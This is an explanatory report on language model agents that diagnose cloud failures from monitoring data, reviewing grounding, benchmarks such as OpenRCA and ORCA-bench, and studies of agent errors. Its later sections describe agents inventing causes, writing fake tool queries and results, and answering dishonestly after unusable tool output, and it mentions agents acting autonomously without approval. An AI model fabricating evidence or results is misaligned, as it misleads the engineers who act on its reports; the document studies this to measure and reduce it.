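# Grounding and Conflicting Evidence in Language Model Agents That Read Monitoring Data

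## Monitoring data, the agents that read it, and what grounding means

Monitoring data, or telemetry, is the stream of measurements and messages that a computer system emits about its own state. Engineers read it to find out why a website has slowed down or how an intruder got in. They now leave some of this reading to language model agents, programs in which a large language model decides what to look up, reads the result and then decides what to do next. The agent usually finishes by naming a cause and recommending a repair. The engineer who receives the recommendation is often in a hurry and may not have seen the data behind it. A recommendation is grounded when the evidence the agent obtained is enough to support it, whether or not the recommendation is correct.

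### What a system records about itself

Take an online shop whose checkout has become slow. When a customer presses the pay button, the checkout service calls a payment service. The payment service first looks up the customer's past orders in the orders database, as a check against fraud, and then asks an outside card provider to make the charge. If no answer arrives within five seconds, checkout drops the call and tries again. The shop's monitoring holds lines like these:

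| Kind of data | Sample line |
|---|---|
| Alert | `14:05:00 FIRING checkout latency p95=5.2s limit=1s` |
| Metric | `14:00-14:05 orders-db cpu_percent max=100` |
| Log | `14:02:07 ERROR checkout trace=7f3a payment call timed out after 5000 ms` |
| Trace | `7f3a 14:02:02 checkout 5016 ms > payment 5000 ms > order lookup 12 ms, card provider 4980 ms` |

An alert is a message that a monitoring rule sends when a measurement crosses a limit. In this alert, the slowest 5% of checkout requests took more than 5.2 seconds.

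OpenTelemetry's *Observability primer*, the introduction to an open standard for monitoring data, defines metrics as numbers aggregated over a period of time. Aggregation makes them easy to store and compare, but it discards detail. The sample line, for example, gives the database's highest processor load in five minutes but not when it occurred. Different failures can also produce much the same numbers. Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026) single out this weakness in *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, their survey of agents for running networks and cloud services.

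A log is a timestamped message from one component. Its text can be very specific, but it usually lacks context such as where in the program the call came from. Wording also varies between components, so analysis tools often start by reducing each message to a template, which is the constant text left after the changing values are removed. In a survey of 183 papers on language models in IT operations, Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2025) give the example of a long line of timestamps and hardware codes that is reduced to "instruction cache parity error corrected".

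A trace follows a single request through all the services that handle it. It consists of nested spans, one for each piece of work. In the sample, the payment span contains the order lookup and the call to the card provider. This nesting makes traces the best of these records for answering questions about cause. However, Bilal and colleagues point out that systems keep only a sample of their traces, that some services emit none, and that the identifier linking the spans can get lost between services.

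### From symptom to cause

The metric and the log line in the table have two possible explanations. In the first, something has overloaded the database, perhaps a badly written query that went live that morning, so the order lookup slows down and checkout times out waiting for payment. In the second, the card provider has slowed down. Checkout times out and tries again, every retry repeats the order lookup, and the retries saturate the database. Reducing the load on the database fixes the problem in the first case. In the second, customers would still wait for the card provider, and the shop needs to limit the retries or switch providers.

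Root cause analysis means finding the component and fault that started a failure, as opposed to its later symptoms. The symptoms can differ from the original fault because services depend on one another. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Microservice RCA with a Fault Propagation-Aware Benchmark* (2025) describes how one fault can set off a cascade of failures across the system. A full answer often gives the component, the reason and the time.

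In the shop's case, the trace can show whether the card provider or the database caused the slowdown. It records a request from the start of the slowdown, when the order lookup still took 12 milliseconds and the card provider took almost all of the five seconds. If the two times had been reversed, they would have pointed to the database.

If an agent finds the cause, it does so in a loop of querying the data and revising its hypotheses. The alert arrives at 14:05. The agent might first guess that the database is at fault and query its processor load. The result is 100%, which supports the guess. A second query, for checkout's error messages, returns the payment timeouts. These are consistent with a database fault but also suggest another explanation, so the agent adds it to its list of hypotheses and requests an early trace, which should look different under each one. After reading the trace,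 the agent rejects the database hypothesis and recommends pausing the retries and switching card providers. It could also have stopped after the first query and written a plausible report that recommended the wrong repair.

What an agent queries matters as much as how it reads the result. Large systems record thousands of metrics, and *Agentic Memory Enhanced Recursive Reasoning for Root Cause Localization in Microservices* (2026) reports that most of them stay stable during a failure, so its metric-reading agent retrieves only those that deviate markedly. This sensibly limits what the agent has to read. In the shop, though, the filter would rank the database first, while the card provider belongs to another company and may have no metrics there.

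Bilal and colleagues write the record of an investigation as

$$E = ((\tau_1, y_1), \dots, (\tau_n, y_n)),$$

where each $\tau_i$ is a query with its arguments and each $y_i$ is the output that came back. They call $E$ an evidence trace, which has nothing to do with traces of requests. It gives a reviewer something to hold the recommendation against: if the report blames the card provider and no pair in $E$ concerns the card provider, the claim came from somewhere else.

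### Where agents work, and what they may do unaided

Large cloud companies sell agents of this kind for IT operations. According to *Working with DevOps Agent*, documentation from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, its agent starts investigating automatically when an incident comes in. It reads metrics, logs, traces, code changes and deployment history, determines a root cause and proposes a plan to mitigate it. In one demonstration that AWS describes, an alarm about server errors triggered an investigation. The agent tested several hypotheses and within five minutes traced the errors to a code change that overloaded a database with writes. It suggested more capacity or a rollback. This is the vendor's own account of a case that went well. AWS made a successor, Ops Agent, generally available at its 2026 re:Invent conference. An executive described it as helping to "investigate and resolve issues",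 according to MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Unveils AI Agent Database Tools and Ops Agent at AWS re:Invent* (2026).

Users can partly control how much an agent does without approval. Azure SRE Agent, Microsoft's product for the same job, has a Review mode, in which it proposes a change and waits for an administrator to approve it, and an Autonomous mode, in which it makes the change and reports afterwards. Microsoft recommends Review for production incidents and security alerts, but its documentation lists Autonomous as the default for incident response plans. A customer who doesn't change the default therefore gets an agent that acts without waiting for approval, within the permissions it holds. Those permissions can be broad. Microsoft states that the agent can run any command available in Azure's command-line tool, including commands that restart services or assign access rights. Review mode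 covers only such infrastructure operations, so the agent sends emails and chat messages without asking for approval.

Security teams use similar agents to investigate alerts and to explain how software weaknesses arise. *SoK* (2025), a review of security agents, describes modern systems that propose a cause, test it and revise it if the test contradicts it.

Published evidence is scarcer for agents with more authority to act. Among the 13 operational systems that Bilal and colleagues compared, one only reads and summarises, seven diagnose using tools, and five propose changes or carry out limited ones. No evaluation of any of the 13 covered the whole process of proposing a change, checking it independently, executing it and rolling it back. For most of these agents, any protection against a bad repair therefore depends on the quality of the diagnosis and on the person who reads it.

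### Four questions about evidence

A conclusion has support if it follows from the evidence. An agent that reads a 12-millisecond lookup and still names the database as the cause has drawn an unsupported conclusion. *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (2026), a study of reasoning failures in root cause analysis, includes a simple test of support in which annotators compare timestamps and mark any diagnosis whose cause comes after its effect. Agents can also misjudge what a result is evidence of. *Cloud-OpsBench* (2026), a set of test cases for diagnosing cloud failures, describes an agent that checks a connection using the wrong port number. The connection fails, and the agent may then treat its own mistake as a symptom of the production system.

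Evidence is sufficient when there is enough of it to support a claim. The shop's metric is enough to show that the database reached full load at some point between 14:00 and 14:05, and the log line is enough to show that a payment call timed out. Together they do not show which problem came first. Even the trace shows only where one request was delayed. A claim about the whole slowdown needs several more traces from the first minutes, because order lookups also become slow once the retries have saturated the database. A trace from 14:20 could therefore suggest that the database was the cause even if the slowdown began with the card provider. The annotators' instructions in *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* divide sufficiency into six items: timing, frequency, mechanism, provenance, granularity and discriminability. In the shop example, discriminability would be the evidence's ability to distinguish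 the database explanation from the card provider explanation.

Integrity concerns whether a record came from the component it names and reached the agent unaltered. Assessing it involves provenance, which is the record of where a piece of data came from, who could write to it and what changed it. Bilal and colleagues class signed configuration files as authoritative, past incident reports as advisory, and log text that users can influence as untrusted. The last class is easy to overlook. For example, when a form fails, the name a customer typed into it may end up in an error message that an agent later reads.

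Currency is whether the evidence still holds. If the card provider recovers at 14:20 and the agent recommends switching providers at 14:40, the recommendation is based on an outdated trace, even though the trace was authentic and sufficient when the agent read it.

Grounding covers support and sufficiency but not integrity or currency, so a recommendation can be fully grounded in false data. Suppose someone with access to the shop's trace store swaps two figures in every early trace, so that the order lookup appears to take 4,980 milliseconds and the card provider 12. A careful agent reads the metric, the log and a dozen traces, rules out the card provider and recommends relieving the database. Its reasoning has no errors, but the recommendation is wrong. A bug that attaches the wrong labels to spans would have the same effect.

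Conversely, an agent can be correct by luck. Suppose it reads the alert and one log line, then names the card provider because timeouts in payment calls often come from there, and it is right. Next month an overloaded database produces the same log line, and the agent gives the same answer, which is now wrong.

Kwok, Lin and Luo (2026), in *DataTrace*, measured how often this occurs in a neighbouring field, the diagnosis of faults in data pipelines, where programs pass tables of figures from one to the next. They planted faults in working pipelines, so that they knew both the true cause and a path of objects, $\pi^*$, that establishes it. With $V(T)$ for the set of objects that an agent inspected during its investigation $T$, they define evidence recall as

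$$\mathrm{ER}(T) = \frac{|V(T) \cap \pi^*|}{|\pi^*|}$$

and count a correct answer as a lucky guess if this share falls below one half. In their worked case a dashboard shows daily revenue of $124 million where $127 million is right, because a step further up the pipeline serves the previous day's exchange rates. No error message appears anywhere. One agent inspects the rates and the payments and follows the dependencies down to the revenue table, for a recall of 1. Another reads only the dashboard figure and a build log and names the same culprit. (The paper scores the second agent at one third, although neither item is on the path it lists; at zero the verdict would be the same.) Seven commercial models found the true cause in 48% of cases on average, and for the average model 18% of those correct answers were lucky guesses.

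That 18% could be too high or too low. An agent can open a table without reasoning from it, so some answers that pass may still be guesses, and an agent that proves its case by a route other than the one accepted path gets too little credit. But the same pattern appears in cloud diagnosis. *Cloud-OpsBench* examines three investigations in which the agent identified the right component and cause but scored zero for evidence. In one of them, the agent correctly reports that a traffic-routing rule does not match the labels on the machines behind it, but it never retrieved those labels.

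### When the evidence does not settle the matter

Evidence is missing when no record that the agent has obtained bears on the point. In the shop, for example, the system may have discarded every trace from the first minutes. A record that does not exist is a different problem from one the agent failed to fetch, and *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* (2026) tries to separate the two. It gives a second agent the correct answer and has it work backwards through the data. The failure counts as a gap in reasoning if the data contained the signal needed to identify the answer, and as a limit of the data if no reachable source held it. The paper treats its count of data limits as a lower bound, because an agent that knows the answer can always build a chain of reasoning towards it, even when the evidence alone would not have singled it out. Missing data is also weak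 evidence in itself. Zhang and colleagues note that metric values often get lost in transmission or storage, so a gap in a chart need not mean that anything failed.

Ambiguous evidence is present and authentic but fits more than one cause. The database metric and the payment log are examples. Both are accurate under either explanation, though people tend to describe them as conflicting because one draws attention to the database and the other to payments. Collecting more of the same evidence does not help, because a thousand more timeout messages would fit both explanations as well as the first one did. It helps to find a record that would differ depending on which explanation is true.

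Two sources contradict each other when they cannot both be right about the same thing. Suppose the payment service logs its own calls to the card provider, and its log gives 200 milliseconds for a call that took 4,980 milliseconds according to the trace. At least one record is wrong, and the agent has to check clocks, labels and write access before it looks for causes. Picking the figure that fits its current hypothesis would hide the contradiction.

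A source may also contradict what the model expects from its training. The trace shows a 12-millisecond lookup in a database that the metric shows at full load. A model trained on a lot of text about overloaded databases will expect slow lookups, and it might discard the trace as faulty. The two records are in fact consistent, because the load peaked at some point in a five-minute window and the lookup took place near the start of that window. In other cases the expectation could be more reliable than the trace, for instance if someone had tampered with the trace. The agent can't judge whether an expectation is right by how strong it is, so it has to find another record that tests the expectation.

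In each of these situations, an agent can keep looking, commit to an answer, or abstain, which means declining to name a cause or to act because the evidence is inconclusive. Bilal and colleagues want machine-enforceable rules that specify in advance when an agent should abstain. Their examples include missing evidence that the task requires, ambiguity that no available query can resolve, and repeated contradictory observations. They list no rule for evidence that conflicts with the model's own expectations. Such a rule would be hard to write because nothing in $E$ shows whether the model has discarded a conflicting record.

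## How agents misdiagnose cloud failures in the OpenRCA benchmark

OpenRCA is a public benchmark that tests whether a language model can find the root cause of a failure in raw monitoring data. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) selected its 335 failures from recordings of three systems: a telecom company's databases (Telecom, 51 failures), a bank (Bank, 136) and an online marketplace (Market, 148). The recordings hold 523 million lines of metrics, logs and traces, though Telecom has no logs. Market follows the design of Online Boutique, a demonstration shop for software developers, and people triggered its failures on purpose, although the paper presents all three as real-world systems.

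For each failure, the agent receives a half-hour window and a question. In one case, it must identify the component and the reason behind a failure on Market between 09:00 and 09:30 on 20 March 2022. A full diagnosis consists of the component, the reason and the onset time, but most questions require only one or two of these. The agent picks components and reasons from lists in its prompt, and its onset time can be off by up to a minute. It gets a point only if every requested element is right. It gets nothing for abstaining, so guessing can only help its score.

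OpenRCA lists five possible reasons for failures in Telecom, so when a question asks only for the reason, a blind guess is right about one time in five. An OpenRCA score measures how often an agent is correct, so it may include correct answers that are not grounded in the monitoring data.

Half an hour of data is far more than a model can read at once. Xu and colleagues built an agent in which a controller decides what to examine, and an executor writes and runs Python code to examine it, then sends back a summary. With Claude 3.5, this agent solved 11.34% of the cases, the best result in the 2025 paper. When the researchers put a sample of the data directly into the prompt, the same model solved 3.88%, or 5.37% if engineers had first chosen the most useful metrics.

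*EviRCA* (Wang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) reports a higher figure than these, 43.9%, for a system in which ordinary code finds the anomalies and the model only interprets them. Studies of failed runs help explain why this division of labour works better.

### Twelve pitfalls in 1,675 runs

Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Systematically Fail at Cloud Root Cause Analysis?*, ran OpenRCA's own agent on all 335 cases with each of five models. Scores ranged from 3.9% for Claude Sonnet 4 to 12.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The runs averaged 11 steps each, too much for people to read in full, so the researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 read them and describe any errors it found. They merged these descriptions into 12 types of pitfall, turned each type into a yes-or-no question and had the model answer these questions for each run. They say they verified every classification themselves.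 One run can contain several pitfalls.

| Pitfall | What went wrong | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination in interpretation | The agent gave the data a meaning they did not have | 71.2% of runs |
| Incomplete exploration | It skipped a relevant component or metric | 63.9% of runs |
| Symptom as cause | It took a symptom for the root cause | 39.9% of runs |
| Code generation error | Its code did not run correctly | 27.2% of runs |
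| Limited telemetry coverage | It relied on a single kind of data | 26.9% of runs |
| Timestamp error | It analysed the wrong period | 23.3% of runs |
| No cross-validation | It did not check a finding against another source | 18.6% of runs |
| Instruction-code mismatch | The code did not do what the controller wanted | 18.8% of steps |
| Meaningless repetition | The agent repeated an approach that had failed | 8.3% of steps |
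| Misattributed evidence | The controller mistook what the executor's result was about | 3.4% of steps |
| Step limit | The agent ran out of steps | 4.1% of runs |
| Out of memory | The program crashed for lack of memory | 2 of 41 Bank cases |

The most common pitfall is misreading the data, a failure of support. Each of the five models did this in 67% to 80% of its runs. The second most common is incomplete exploration, a failure of sufficiency, as when an agent checks processor load everywhere but never queries the network. This occurred in 54% to 74% of each model's runs. Coding errors varied much more between models, from 1.8% of runs for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 65.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.

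Kim and colleagues don't compare successful runs with failed ones, so these rates measure how common the pitfalls are but not how much harm they do. The percentages of steps also seem to come from a sample, because the counts behind them imply about 2,150 steps, while 1,675 runs of 11 steps each would contain more than 18,000.

The researchers then tested two new prompts on Claude Sonnet 4, using 70 Bank cases, to try to fix these errors. One prompt required a hypothesis for every family of metrics. The agent looked at more metrics but misread them about as often as before. The other prompt described the common pitfalls and told the agent to avoid them. The agent acknowledged the warnings but made the same mistakes.

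Better communication between controller and executor helped more. The controller received the executor's code and complete output, including error messages, and the executor received the controller's full analysis. Communication pitfalls fell by up to 15 percentage points, and runs took 22% less time. Accuracy also rose, but the counts are tiny. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved three of 41 cases, up from one. A separate program that monitored memory use ended the crashes.

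Kim and colleagues conclude that the agent framework is the main bottleneck, since models of different makes and prices all had the same two problems. The shared problems don't quite establish this, because models that learned from similar text could also share a weakness, and the researchers themselves attribute the misreadings to the way language models generate text. The choice of model also matters. *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* reports results for the same agent with GPT-5.2 that work out to about 22% of all cases, nearly twice Gemini 2.5 Pro's score.

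### Reasoning from ready-made alerts

*Stalled, Biased, and Confused*, a study from the University of Waterloo, comes close to testing whether models do well without the framework, as they should if the framework were the whole problem. The researchers removed the code writing, the search for anomalies and the second agent. They used standard statistical methods to turn the data into alerts in advance, for instance whenever a metric moved more than three standard deviations from its mean. The model got these alerts and access to a map of the system showing which services depended on each other and which machines hosted them. It then had to give three ranked hypotheses, each with a component, a type of fault and the path by which the fault had spread.

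The study tested six open models from the Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek and Command families, with 3 to 104 billion parameters. It used OpenRCA's 148 Market failures and 152 failures from GAIA, a collection from a smaller system. In one set-up, the model answered in a single pass. In another, it looked up alerts and connections one at a time and reasoned after each. In a third, it wrote a plan before it started. The researchers ran 48,000 scenarios.

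Accuracy was still low. On Market, the best model, Qwen 3 with 32 billion parameters, named the right component and fault type in its top hypothesis in 3.5% of cases, and in one of its three hypotheses in 8.8%. Three random guesses would succeed in 0.4%. On GAIA, which has fewer components and only five fault categories, the best figure for three hypotheses was 36%. These figures can't be compared directly with OpenRCA scores, because every case required both the component and the fault type, and none required a time. Tools seldom made the diagnosis more accurate. They helped Llama 3.3 give more fault paths that exist on the map, but those weren't necessarily the paths the faults took.

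A simpler framework and ready-made alerts did not make these models good at diagnosis. The study included no leading commercial models, so it is unclear how far this applies to stronger ones.

The researchers listed 16 types of reasoning failure and had GPT-5 look for them in 3,073 runs. Two of the researchers reviewed 30 of its annotations and report a Cohen's kappa of 0.92, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Single-pass runs contained 4.6 failures on average, and runs with step-by-step lookups contained 5.1. The most common group was weak claims within a single hypothesis: evidence that does not exist, evidence too thin for the conclusion, causes that come after their effects, and causal links that neither the alerts nor the map support. Mistakes specific to diagnosis, such as blaming the component that reports a symptom, differed little between models.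 Stalling and endless speculation occurred mostly in the smaller models.

Four failures went most clearly with wrong answers:

- The model settled on one hypothesis too early.
- It repeated itself without making progress.
- It picked its evidence arbitrarily.
- It kept a belief that later evidence contradicted.

When one of these failures was present, accuracy was at least 15 percentage points lower. This is a correlation, and a hard case could cause both the bad reasoning and the wrong answer. Runs with insufficient evidence, however, were correct more often than runs without that failure. The researchers attribute this to the requirement to give three hypotheses. A model with one good idea had to invent two more, and the run counted as correct if any of the three was right.

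Accuracy often went up when the researchers withheld trace alerts, which seems to conflict with the usefulness of traces for finding causes. These alerts were numerous and noisy, and the models focused on which service had called which and ignored other connections, such as services sharing a machine.

### A wrong answer with the evidence at hand

*How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* audits diagnoses of 70 failures from one of Market's two deployments. The audit's second agent works backwards from the correct label. The diagnoses came from the researchers' own pipeline, in which scripts extracted the anomalous metric readings and GPT-5.2 then listed the anomalies, grouped them by component and time, analysed each group, selected the cause and reflected on the choice.

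One failed run concerns the half hour from 09:30 on 21 March 2022. The true cause of the cloud failure was the shipping service, which started reading very large amounts of data from disk at about 09:54.

1. The agent grouped the anomalies and found the shipping service, with the right onset time.
2. It described the group in words, including "very large fs reads", meaning reads from the file system. It did not write down the figures, although the data showed 8,338 read operations and 2,410 megabytes at one reading, where anything above zero counted as anomalous.
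3. For the checkout service it did write down the figures, which were 431 operations and 15.5 megabytes.
4. It dismissed the shipping service in one line because its trouble had begun later, and so was probably a consequence of something else.
5. It named the checkout service as the cause and an overloaded processor as the reason.

The shipping service had read about 155 times as much data from disk as checkout, but the agent never compared the two figures. It also dismissed a later candidate without checking, as the procedure required, that nothing in that component's own metrics could have started the trouble. The disk reads could have, and the agent had already noticed them, so it had sufficient evidence.

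The audit judged 80 of 210 answers about the faulty component, the reason for the fault and its onset time to be correct. For 120 of the 130 wrong answers, it found a chain of reasoning, grounded in the monitoring data, that led to the right answer. It found none for the other ten, eight of which concerned the reason for the fault. Because the same model made the predictions and audited them, the researchers asked two site reliability engineers, who keep such systems running, to judge a sample of 30. The engineers agreed with the audit (kappa 0.70 and 0.92) at least as well as with each other (0.63). However, like the model during the audit, they knew the correct answers, which could have biased their judgments.

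The agent may have reasoned badly in these cases because it didn't know which patterns indicate which faults. The researchers reran the shipping case with hand-written rules, one of which treated sustained reads above 100 megabytes as a sign of a disk-read fault. In the rerun, the agent recorded the figures and rejected checkout. This is weak evidence, because the researchers wrote the rules after inspecting failures from the same deployment. A better test used rules that a model had derived from the audit reports. On Market's other deployment, which contributed no reports, these rules raised the score from 14.1% to 35.9%, and the gain remained significant after a correction for the number of comparisons. With rules that the same model wrote from only the fault and metric names, the score was 19.2%.

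### Why the earliest anomaly misleads

In the shipping case, the agent preferred checkout because checkout's anomalies came first. The fourth step of the procedure was to favour the earliest candidate. Although a cause can't come after its effect, this rule often led the agent to put the onset at the very edge of the half-hour window, where no fault in the benchmark began.

The researchers tested the rule by deleting it and keeping the rest of the procedure. On the second Market deployment, the share of predicted onsets at the edge of the window fell from 53% to 15%, and the median error in the onset time fell from 700 seconds to 34. The agent solved 19 of 78 cases instead of 11, and it solved 22 when the whole five-step procedure was deleted. These are single runs, and the gain from deleting the whole procedure was not statistically significant after correction, but the change in onset times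 is large.

The likely explanation is that the windows overlap with the effects of earlier faults. In the first deployment, people triggered faults a median of 26.6 minutes apart, so a half-hour window can open while the system is still showing the effects of the previous fault. An agent that looks for the earliest anomaly then finds one caused by that previous fault. The researchers haven't tested this explanation directly. If it is right, the anomalies are real but come from a different failure, and an agent would need to look at the minutes before the window to recognize this.

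### Extracting the evidence before the model reasons

EviRCA's first stage uses no language model. Its code calculates the normal range of every metric from a full day of data and looks for sustained departures from that range within the window. The test depends on how the metric usually behaves. For example, if a metric is normally near zero, a rise must also be large in absolute terms, so that tiny increases don't count as anomalies. Other code looks for slow or failed calls in traces and for bursts of informative messages in logs.

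Each finding goes onto an evidence card, which lists the component, resource type, onset time, supporting metrics and possible reasons. The code also compares containers, the packages in which individual copies of a service run. If several containers on the same machine slow down together, it adds a card for the machine, but if only one does, it leaves the card assigned to that container.

The model reads the cards and tries to tell the cause from its consequences. It can use a few read-only tools, for example to see how a metric changes over time or which services call each other, but it cannot write code or open the raw data. The onset time comes from the card, so the model doesn't have to calculate it.

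In Wang and colleagues' worked example, a Telecom failure between 04:00 and 04:30, the code produced six cards: two for databases with short spikes in connections between 04:01 and 04:03, two for slow containers and two for machines with high processor load. The earliest-first rule would have selected a database. However, the measure of overall system health did not worsen until 04:19, so the model dismissed the spikes as too early and too brief. One container had slowed the most, by a factor of 3.9, and its processor load had been exceptionally high since 04:19. Its neighbour on the same machine was healthy, which made a fault in the machine unlikely. The model correctly blamed the container's processor.

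The table compares EviRCA with OpenRCA's own agent and with RCAFlow, a 2026 system that turns troubleshooting documents into workflows for agents to follow. RCAFlow's figures are as quoted in *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* The totals for RCAFlow and GPT-5.2 are averages across the benchmark's three systems, weighted by number of cases.

| System | Model | Bank | Telecom | Market | All cases |
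|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRCA's agent | deepseek-v4-pro | 17.6% | 11.8% | 9.5% | 13.1% |
| OpenRCA's agent | GPT-5.2 | 27.9% | 29.4% | 14.2% | 22.1% |
| RCAFlow | DeepSeek-V3 | 40.4% | 47.1% | 34.5% | 38.8% |
| EviRCA | qwen3.7-plus | 47.8% | 56.9% | 28.4% | 40.6% |
| EviRCA | deepseek-v4-pro | 52.2% | 62.7% | 29.7% | 43.9% |

With the same model, deepseek-v4-pro, EviRCA solved more than three times as many cases as OpenRCA's agent, and the model processed 15 to 26 times less text. This supports Kim and colleagues' view of the framework much more strongly than the similar error rates did. RCAFlow did almost as well overall, and better than EviRCA on Market, by giving its agents written knowledge about how to handle faults. Without that knowledge, its score fell to between 10% and 16% on the three systems.

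Wang and colleagues switched off parts of EviRCA one at a time. On Telecom, the score fell by 45.1 percentage points without traces and by 37.3 without the grouping of containers by machine or service. On Market, removing traces lowered the score by only 0.7 points. This largely resolves the conflict with the Waterloo result, since that study used Market and GAIA but not Telecom. The form of the data may also matter, because EviRCA condenses the traces into a few cards, while the Waterloo models received long lists of alerts.

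EviRCA needs some preparation for each system. Someone has to describe the files, the components and how they depend on each other, and may add a paragraph of advice for the model. Removing that advice lowered the score on Telecom by 11.8 points and made little or no difference elsewhere, so Wang and colleagues argue that they did not simply tune the prompt to the benchmark. This is a fair argument about the prompt, but the rules for detecting anomalies stayed in place throughout, and all the tests used the same three systems, so it is unclear how well the rules would work on a fourth.

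In most of the remaining errors, as in the audit, the agent had evidence about the right component but drew the wrong conclusion from it. When a failure had a single fault, the true component was missing from the cards in 22.5% of wrong answers. In 35%, the model chose a component further down the chain because its anomaly was stronger. It picked the wrong reason in 21% and misread how the fault had spread in 14%.

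### Whether the data contain the labelled causes

A low score on OpenRCA might also result from flaws in the benchmark. One objection is that some of the labelled causes cannot be identified from the data provided. A careful agent should abstain in such cases, but abstaining would count as a wrong answer.

To avoid labels that the data don't support, Xu and colleagues had three experienced engineers check 412 candidate failures against the data. They removed 77 because data were missing, no cause was identifiable or the data pointed to a different cause. This check makes it unlikely that a large share of the remaining labels have no basis in the data. But the agent has to find the cause, which is harder than confirming one that is already known.

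The 2026 audit gives a rough idea of how many problem cases might have been missed. In 69 of the 70 failures, the labelled component had anomalous metric readings, and in 65 it had some within a minute of the labelled onset. But anomalous readings don't always show what is wrong with a component. In one case, the label was packet retransmission, which means that data had to be sent over the network again, but none of the labelled service's 253 anomalous readings showed retransmission. The raw data did include a retransmission metric for the machines that hosted the service, but its values there stayed below the threshold that the researchers' scripts applied, so even this case doesn't prove that OpenRCA's data are inadequate.

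The count of ten wrong answers without a grounded chain is only a lower bound, because the auditing agent knew the labels. A firmer count would require testing whether the same records also fit a different cause, which the audit did not do.

Some labels are awkward in other ways. In the first Market deployment, all 25 failures that the labels attribute to a whole service have a reason that describes a single container. One label names a service called frontend, but the data list only its individual copies, such as frontend-0. 26 of the 70 failures share their half-hour window with another failure. An agent could understand such a failure well and still give an answer that doesn't match the label.

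Wang and colleagues describe many of EviRCA's remaining errors as truly ambiguous, for example when the model has to distinguish network delay from packet loss. Part of their evidence is that two different models failed on mostly the same cases. But both models read the same cards, so they would also fail on the same cases if the cards left out something in the raw data. This happens on Market, where no card included the true component in 89.6% of the failed cases that asked for the reason behind a network fault.

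The objection is therefore probably right about some cases, especially where the question asks for the reason. The audit identified far too few cases to explain an agent's failure on more than half of the benchmark. However, it covered only one Market deployment, and nobody has published a comparable check of the Bank and Telecom labels.

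## Invented causes in the on-call investigations of ORCA-bench

OpenRCA scores every wrong diagnosis as zero, whether the agent misread real data or made the cause up. The difference matters to the engineer who receives the report. Suppose the agent wrongly blames the shop's orders database because its processor load reached 100%. The load is real, so the engineer can open the same chart and see what misled the agent. If the agent instead reports that a security certificate expired at 14:01, although none of its queries returned anything about certificates, the cause is invented because nothing in the investigation record $E$ shows that it happened.

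An invented cause can be plausible. Certificates do expire, and by luck this one might even have expired at 14:01. A cause can also be implausible without being invented, as when an agent finds solid evidence of a fault in a service that checkout never uses and blames the slowdown on it.

ORCA-bench tests agents on the work of an on-call engineer, who responds to alerts. Researchers from Cornell Tech, Columbia University and Traversal, a start-up that sells an agent for this work, built the benchmark. *ORCA-Bench*, Traversal's promotional summary, lists 19 microservices (small programs that call one another), 50 GB of live monitoring data and 1,079 expert-validated incidents. Agents can also read the application's source code, according to the page for Agarwal and Schoenbauer's talk *Production software keeps breaking, and it will only get worse* (2025).

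Traversal reports that the best models identify the root cause in only 25% of incidents and "hallucinate an implausible cause" in up to 40%. The summary does not name the models, give their individual rates or explain the scoring. It later describes the same 40% as cases in which the model hallucinates "a wrong root cause", which could also include plausible mistakes. If a model is right in 25% of incidents and the 40% covers all its wrong causes, it gave no clear answer in the remaining 35%. If the 40% covers only implausible causes, plausible mistakes may make up much of that 35%. The 40% is not a rate of invention under either reading, because measuring invention would require comparing each cause with what the agent's queries returned.

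With 1,079 independent incidents, the margin of error around 25% would be less than three percentage points. That margin doesn't cover how the models would do on other applications, because all the incidents come from one. Traversal also has an interest in a low score for general-purpose models. In *Announcing our Seed and Series A from Sequoia and Kleiner Perkins*, the company claims more than 90% accuracy for its own agent on hundreds of customer incidents, but doesn't explain how it calculated that figure. Its founders include professors at Columbia and Cornell, so the university partners aren't fully independent of the company.

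### An investigation without any data

Grafana Labs' *Knowledge Graph as context for LLMs* (2026) describes a clear case of invention. An employee of the company, which sells monitoring software, accidentally started an agent without any query tools. The agent had to explain a rise in 401 errors, which a web service returns when a request lacks valid login details.

The agent said it would query metrics and logs. It then wrote both a metrics query and the response to it, including a success status and values such as 0.0011. It also wrote a table of such numbers and a confident root cause analysis. The record $E$ was empty, but the transcript appeared to show queries followed by results. A reviewer can therefore rely on $E$ only if it comes from the software that runs the tools, not from the agent's text.

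Grafana Labs concludes that agents tend to make up an answer rather than report that they don't have one. That conclusion is based on a single run on an older model, and the company's production data suggest it is too broad. In one week, the company found 553 alerts that two of its agents had both investigated, one with extra context and one without. Neither agent reached a firm answer on 129 of these alerts.

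The software around the model, called the harness, can contribute to invention. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) reports that 13 models fabricated tool use in 0% to 42.5% of their wrong runs, depending on the model. The commercial models had 469 wrong runs without a tool call. In 462 of these, the model wrote a tool request and its final answer in a single response. The harness did not stop the model after the request, and it accepted a final answer as soon as it found one, so the tool never ran. Qwen2.5-14B called tools in 61% of runs with this harness and in 93.5% when it could use its native tool-call format.

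Real monitoring tools may run but return nothing useful. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) tested this situation with 688 questions about fictional company systems, such as the processor load of a particular server. Every tool call returned an unusable result. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the main model, answered dishonestly in 14.1% of cases, either stating a value the result did not support or giving a false reason for withholding one. It never did this when the tool reported an error, but it did so in 45.3% of cases where the tool reported success and replaced the value with a "redacted" marker.

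Sethi and colleagues also count answers that invent nothing but pass on the unusable content, such as by giving an account balance as "#Zx!!". The empty result is probably the closest case to everyday monitoring, because a metrics query with a misspelt service name usually succeeds and returns an empty list. The dishonest rate for empty results was 8.1%.

The overall rate fell to 0.87% when the model had to state whether retrieval was OK or had FAILED before it answered. This safeguard is easy to add, but every result in the test was unusable, so the test could not show whether it also makes the model reject good data and give fewer useful answers.

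### A side effect mistaken for the cause

Grafana Labs also ran a controlled experiment on one of its own incidents, in which the agents had real data but half of the runs still missed the cause. The failure began in the index that the company uses to search logs:

1. A customer started putting large blocks of structured text into an indexed field. The field went from about 2,700 distinct values a day to more than 86,000, and each value needed its own index entry.
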